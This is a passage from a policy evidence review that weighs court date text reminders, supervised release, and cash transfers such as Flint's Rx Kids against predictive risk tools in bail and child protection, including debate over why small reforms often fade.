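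Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, ran a larger trial in a county of over 700,000 people, where most cases concerned traffic offences. They randomly assigned more than 30,000 defendants to get texts or nothing. Of those who got no texts, 21% missed their hearing, and the texts reduced that share by 39%. Some defendants could also text questions to court staff, but this made little further difference. Part of the improvement came from people who rescheduled their hearing, which the researchers did not count as missing it.

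Emanuel and Ho also studied the effects of missing a hearing. In the more serious cases, it led to a warrant, but they found no increase in new cases or jail bookings, perhaps because the local police didn't actively pursue such warrants. In minor traffic cases, it raised what people paid in fines and fees by about $80, or 60%, so the reminders helped those defendants modestly, by saving them money.

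In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, to receive court date reminders or not. Courts issued warrants for missed dates for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. Because these percentages represent only roughly 185 people without reminders and 150 with them, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

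Each message costs less than a cent, according to Results for America's *Text messages to improve court appearance rates*. A court that sent a dozen texts to each of 1,000 clients would pay under $120 in message fees, and at the Santa Clara rate about 14 fewer of those clients would go to jail. Software and staff time would add to the cost, but these overheads would have to be very large before the program stopped being worth the money.

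Not every trial succeeded. An earlier version of the Santa Clara paper, *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023), compares five previous experiments:

| Trial | Defendants | Missed hearing or warrant without reminders | Change with reminders, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 | 0.51 |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 | 0.07 |
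| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 | 0.08 |
| Fishbane, Ouss and Shah | 20,234 | 37.9% | −9.9 | Below 0.01 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 | Below 0.01 |

The first trial was small. If its two groups were about equal in size, its margin of error was around five points either way, so a reduction of three points is still possible, but one of eight or ten points in that court is unlikely. Reminders probably help in most places, but a court shouldn't count on the 39% reduction that Emanuel and Ho found.

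### Supervised release in place of cash bail

With supervised release, defendants go home without paying bail and keep in touch with an officer until their case ends. The evidence on supervised release is thinner. *Exploring Alternatives to Cash Bail* (Barno, Nevárez Martínez and Williams, 2019) studied a programme that Orange County, California, began in February 2016 for people charged with felonies who had no past conviction for a violent crime. California's median bail was then $50,000, more than five times the median elsewhere in the country.

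Barno and colleagues compared 2,814 people from 2015 with 3,818 from the programme's first year and found that the programme did not significantly increase the share of eligible defendants whom the county released at or before their first hearing. But defendants on supervised release were significantly less likely to miss court than similar defendants who had paid bail. If that difference is real, supervised release can spare people the expense of bail without reducing court attendance.

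The apparent effect of supervision on missed hearings may not be entirely real, because nobody assigned defendants at random. Probation officers recommended people for supervision and a judge made the final choice, so the supervised group may have been more reliable from the start. Nearly everyone under supervision also got a court reminder, and reminders alone reduce missed hearings in most trials. A county could find out how much supervision adds by giving everyone reminders and randomly assigning some people to see an officer as well. The answer matters for the budget because weekly visits and electronic monitoring need staff, while text messages need hardly any.

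Orange County's programme also uses prediction. Officers gave each person a score from 1 to 9, based on facts such as missed hearings, employment and drug use, and the score determined how closely probation watched them. Barno and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives some support for this approach. In that study, low-risk defendants who had to take drug tests or wear a location monitor failed more often than similar people without those conditions. A simple score, which doesn't require a linked database, can help a county avoid imposing such conditions on low-risk people.

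### Cash and reports of maltreatment

The argument for cash is that much of what agencies record as neglect comes from a lack of money. CBPP's *Increasing Families' Incomes Helps Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement*, a review by a think tank that campaigns for income support, reports that 63% of confirmed US maltreatment cases in 2024 involved only neglect. A parent with more money can buy food or pay for childcare, and may also be under less strain.

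Researchers have mostly tested whether money reduces referrals to child protection by comparing families who received different amounts because of timing. A baby born on 31 December brings the family a tax refund for that year, while a baby born on 1 January does not. Katherine Rittenhouse compared low-income families on either side of the new year and found that each extra $1,000 in the child's infancy reduced referrals by about 3% over the child's first years. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, and the amount varies. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) used that variation and found that each $1,000 made a child 10% less likely to be referred by age three, and 15% less likely to have a confirmed referral.

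Neither study is a randomised trial, though the new year comparison comes close. An experiment in Wisconsin did assign families at random. It let some mothers on welfare keep all the child support that fathers paid, while the state kept part of the payments due to other mothers. Mothers who kept the full amount were 10% less likely to have a report that the agency accepted for investigation.

The largest recent claim comes from Flint, Michigan, one of the poorest cities in the country. Since January 2024 a programme called Rx Kids has offered every expectant mother there $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year, whatever her income. Nearly all of them take it. Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement*, compared Flint with 21 other Michigan cities of similar size, poverty and racial make-up:

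| Infants with a maltreatment allegation by six months | Born 2021–2023 | Born 2024 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 21.7% | 15.5% | −6.2 |
| Comparison cities | 19.5% | 20.6% | +1.1 |

The unadjusted difference between those changes is 7.3 points. Agarwal and colleagues then weighted the comparison cities so that their combined trend before 2024 resembled Flint's. This gave a fall of 7.0 points (p = 0.021, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.9), or about a third of Flint's earlier rate. Since Flint mothers had received up to $4,500 by then, the fall is about 7% per $1,000, which is between the tax and Alaska estimates.

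An allegation is a proxy for harm, and critics who object to using re-referrals to measure danger should object here too. When a mother can afford nappies, a nurse may be less likely to call the hotline about a baby who was never in danger. That would spare the family an investigation, but it wouldn't prevent harm. Confirmed allegations also fell in Flint, though not by a statistically significant amount.

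The study also has only one treated city and one year of results. Births in Flint rose after the programme began, and if some of the extra mothers were better off, the allegation rate would have fallen without any change in how families behaved. But Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in who was giving birth, and the number of allegations also fell, by about 57. Two of the programme's leaders co-wrote the study.

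*JAMA Pediatrics* published the study in 2026 with the same main figures, according to Michigan State University's *New Study in JAMA Pediatrics Finds Rx Kids Associated with Significant Reductions*, although it describes the outcome as investigations instead of allegations. Other results from 2026 concern health outcomes, which don't depend on whether someone reports a family. Results for America's *Improving infant and maternal health through unconditional cash payments* reports 18% fewer preterm births and 29% fewer admissions to neonatal intensive care. In Michigan State University's *Neonatal Deaths Cut in Half in Flint Following Rx Kids Implementation*, researchers compare Flint with the rest of the state and acknowledge that the yearly numbers are modest. Flint has about a thousand births a year, so a few deaths can double or halve the rate.

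Sarah Font and Emily Putnam-Hornstein dispute that cash will protect the children in most danger. In *Child maltreatment deaths raise questions about Michigan's funding priorities*, which seems to predate the Flint paper, they review at least 52 child deaths from abuse or neglect over three and a half years in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. More than half involved intentional injury. They doubt that a monthly payment would stop a violent or addicted parent, and say that an earlier evaluation in Flint found no impact. They would rather Michigan filled its caseworker jobs, a fifth of which were vacant. Putnam-Hornstein helped build Allegheny's hotline tool, so both sides of this dispute have a stake in it.

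Their point about violence is a good one, and the wider evidence partly supports it: CBPP says that estimates for physical abuse are smaller and less precise than those for neglect. But most maltreatment reports don't concern that kind of danger. A state could reasonably fund cash assistance to reduce neglect and caseworkers to deal with violence, and it would be a mistake to judge either by whether it solves the problem the other is meant to address.

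Large randomised trials of cash payments have so far provided limited evidence about maltreatment. Baby's First Years gave some low-income mothers a substantial monthly payment and others a much smaller one. The researchers have published no maltreatment results. Mothers who received the larger payment reported more reading and play with their children, and less spanking at age two, but tests of the children's development have mostly shown no difference between the groups. A second large trial, the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, also found better parenting on a survey measure.

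The null results on development don't contradict the Flint study, because a child can be safer or better fed without scoring higher on a language test. But they are evidence against the hope that a modest payment in infancy will transform a child's prospects. An Illinois trial that gives money to families already involved with child protection should test more directly whether cash prevents maltreatment.

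### Why small reforms often fade

Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges drifted back to their old habits, thinks such disappointments are normal. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), she argues that most limited reforms in criminal justice have little lasting effect when researchers test them properly. Her main evidence is a survey of 122 randomised trials from the 50 years before 2006, which covered job training, therapy, boot camps, intensive probation and other programmes. Only 29 of the trials (24%) found a statistically significant improvement.

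Later trials often failed to reproduce the successes. In Minneapolis, arresting suspects after a domestic violence call seemed to reduce later violence, but only one of six follow-up trials found a significant benefit. A Hawaii programme gave people on probation quick, mild punishments for every violation, and their drug use reportedly fell sharply. At least 160 places copied it before trials at five new sites found no detectable improvement. A Chicago programme taught teenagers to slow down before reacting. It reduced violent-crime arrests at first, but its effect on later groups was close to zero.

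Stevenson describes two features of social life that would produce this record. "Stabilizers" pull people back to where they were heading, as when someone finishes a job programme and meets the same employers who wouldn't hire them before. In "cascades", a small push leads to large and lasting change, as when a job leads to a home and the home makes it easier to stay off drugs. Reformers often promise cascades, but researchers rarely find them in trials.

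The argument applies at least as strongly to predictive tools, since a risk score is a small change at the start of a long chain of events. Stevenson would expect the null result on bail in Dane County, and later trials could fail to repeat the borderline result in Colorado, as has happened with other first successes.

The results still suggest that some of the interventions work. If none of the 122 had any effect, luck would make about three look significantly helpful, but 29 did. Many of the trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit. If each had a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, 29 successes would suggest that a little over half of the interventions worked. With an 80% chance, the share would be just over a quarter. Both shares are well above zero, though unpublished failures would lower them.

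According to Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024), the online magazine *Vital City* asked about a dozen social scientists to respond. Sherry Glied makes a similar point about size in *Vital City*'s *The Hubris of Social Scientists*. Early trials of health insurance generally found no effect on deaths, but two later studies, with over 4 million and nearly 9 million people, found that insurance saved lives. Glied expects most new ideas to fail and most successes to be small, as in medicine, where fewer than 2% of drugs in academic preclinical research reach the market.

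Aaron Chalfin objects to the standard itself in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* He points to street lighting, summer jobs and the repair of vacant lots, and asks why an improvement of 5% or 10% shouldn't count. Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, adds that Stevenson never says how many reforms would have to succeed for the optimists to be right. Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig give an example of a lasting success in Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*. A Chicago programme that combined behavioural training with a mentor reduced violent-crime arrests by 39% after two years, and some effects remained after three. Given what happened to the other Chicago programme, it would be better to repeat this one elsewhere before relying on it.

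These replies are right that small gains are worth having, but they concede much of Stevenson's case against anyone who promises to repair a system. That includes both supporters of risk scores and critics who expect a modest programme to do what the scores could not.

Stevenson does make an exception for direct effects. We don't need a trial to know that food relieves hunger, so one of the options Stevenson recommends is to give people what they lack. This distinction helps explain the mixed results on cash and reminders. Cash helps people pay rent and a text helps them get to a hearing, but better test scores or fewer arrests years later are less certain. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* cites court reminders as a simple reform with outsized benefits. They are a fair example, but they mostly affect whether people attend their hearings, which is a direct effect.

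### Comparison with the predictive tools

Risk scores and reminders can be compared reasonably directly only on missed hearings. In Dane County, showing officials a risk score did not significantly change how often defendants missed hearings. Reminders reduced missed hearings clearly in two large trials and less certainly in others. The comparison is imperfect because Dane County's defendants had been arrested, while most of those in Emanuel and Ho's study had traffic tickets, but the Santa Clara trial found that reminders also helped public defender clients. A court that mainly wants better attendance should try reminders first.

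In the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a predictive model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, provided that judges followed it. Text reminders in New York City cut them by about 21% on average among real people, without jailing anyone. The reminders went to people with minor summonses, though, so this doesn't show that they would work as well for defendants whom a judge is considering detaining. The model can also be used to decide whom to hold when a judge fears a violent crime, and reminders can't.

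Text message reminders can also put a court's risk model out of date. Until the court retrains the model on cases in which defendants got reminders, it will overestimate how many people miss court, and judges who trust it may detain some defendants who would now turn up.

For child protection the outcomes mostly don't match:

| Outcome | Colorado tool (randomised) | Rx Kids in Flint (not randomised) |
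|---|---|---|
| Reports to child protection | No detectable change in repeat reports | About a third fewer infants with an allegation |
| Injuries recorded by hospitals | 21% fewer admissions, of borderline significance | Not measured |
| Who took part | Children whom someone had already reported | Nearly every newborn in the city |
| Cost | About $280,000 over two years | Up to $7,500 per family |

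Even the first row compares two different outcomes, preventing a first report about a baby and preventing another report about a child the agency already knows. The Colorado tool also costs far less than the Flint payments. If every Flint mother with a baby born in 2024 received $4,500 by the time the child was six months old, the payments totaled about $4.8 million, or roughly $84,000 for each of the 57 allegations avoided, which is expensive if the only goal is to reduce hotline calls.

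But it would be unfair to count the whole sum as a cost of child protection, because the money also went to about a thousand families who could spend it on rent and food. GiveDirectly, the charity that makes the payments, cites estimates that fewer preterm births may have saved up to $6.2 million in healthcare. A county could easily fund a tool like Colorado's from its technology budget, while a cash programme needs a legislature to decide that poor families, or all new families, should have more money. Because these are different decisions, a good result for the tool or the cash programme isn't an argument against the other.

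### The data these reforms still need

Text reminders can only reach defendants whose phone numbers the court has. Emanuel and Ho excluded defendants who had no number on file or whom the court listed as homeless, and the Santa Clara trial also required a mobile number. The people most likely to miss a hearing may be among those reminders can't reach. ideas42 (2025), a behavioural design organisation, recommends that states run one reminder system for all their courts, even where local courts hold the data, because this costs less and covers more people. Sharing records between agencies for this purpose helps defendants fairly directly.

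Cash programmes differ in how much information they require. Rx Kids requires a mother to show that she lives in the city and is pregnant or has a new baby, but not to report her income. Tax credits depend on income records, and parents who don't file a return can miss out. CBPP suggests that states use data from one benefit to extend eligibility for another automatically, so that families don't have to prove the same facts twice.

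This is data expansion too, and it has some of the same dangers, since another agency could later use a list of poor families or current addresses to find people. But the usual mistakes are different. A wrong phone number means someone doesn't get a reminder, and an outdated income record can delay a payment or cause an overpayment that the family must return. These errors can be serious for a family with no savings, but the family can usually see what went wrong and correct it, which is much harder with a risk score.
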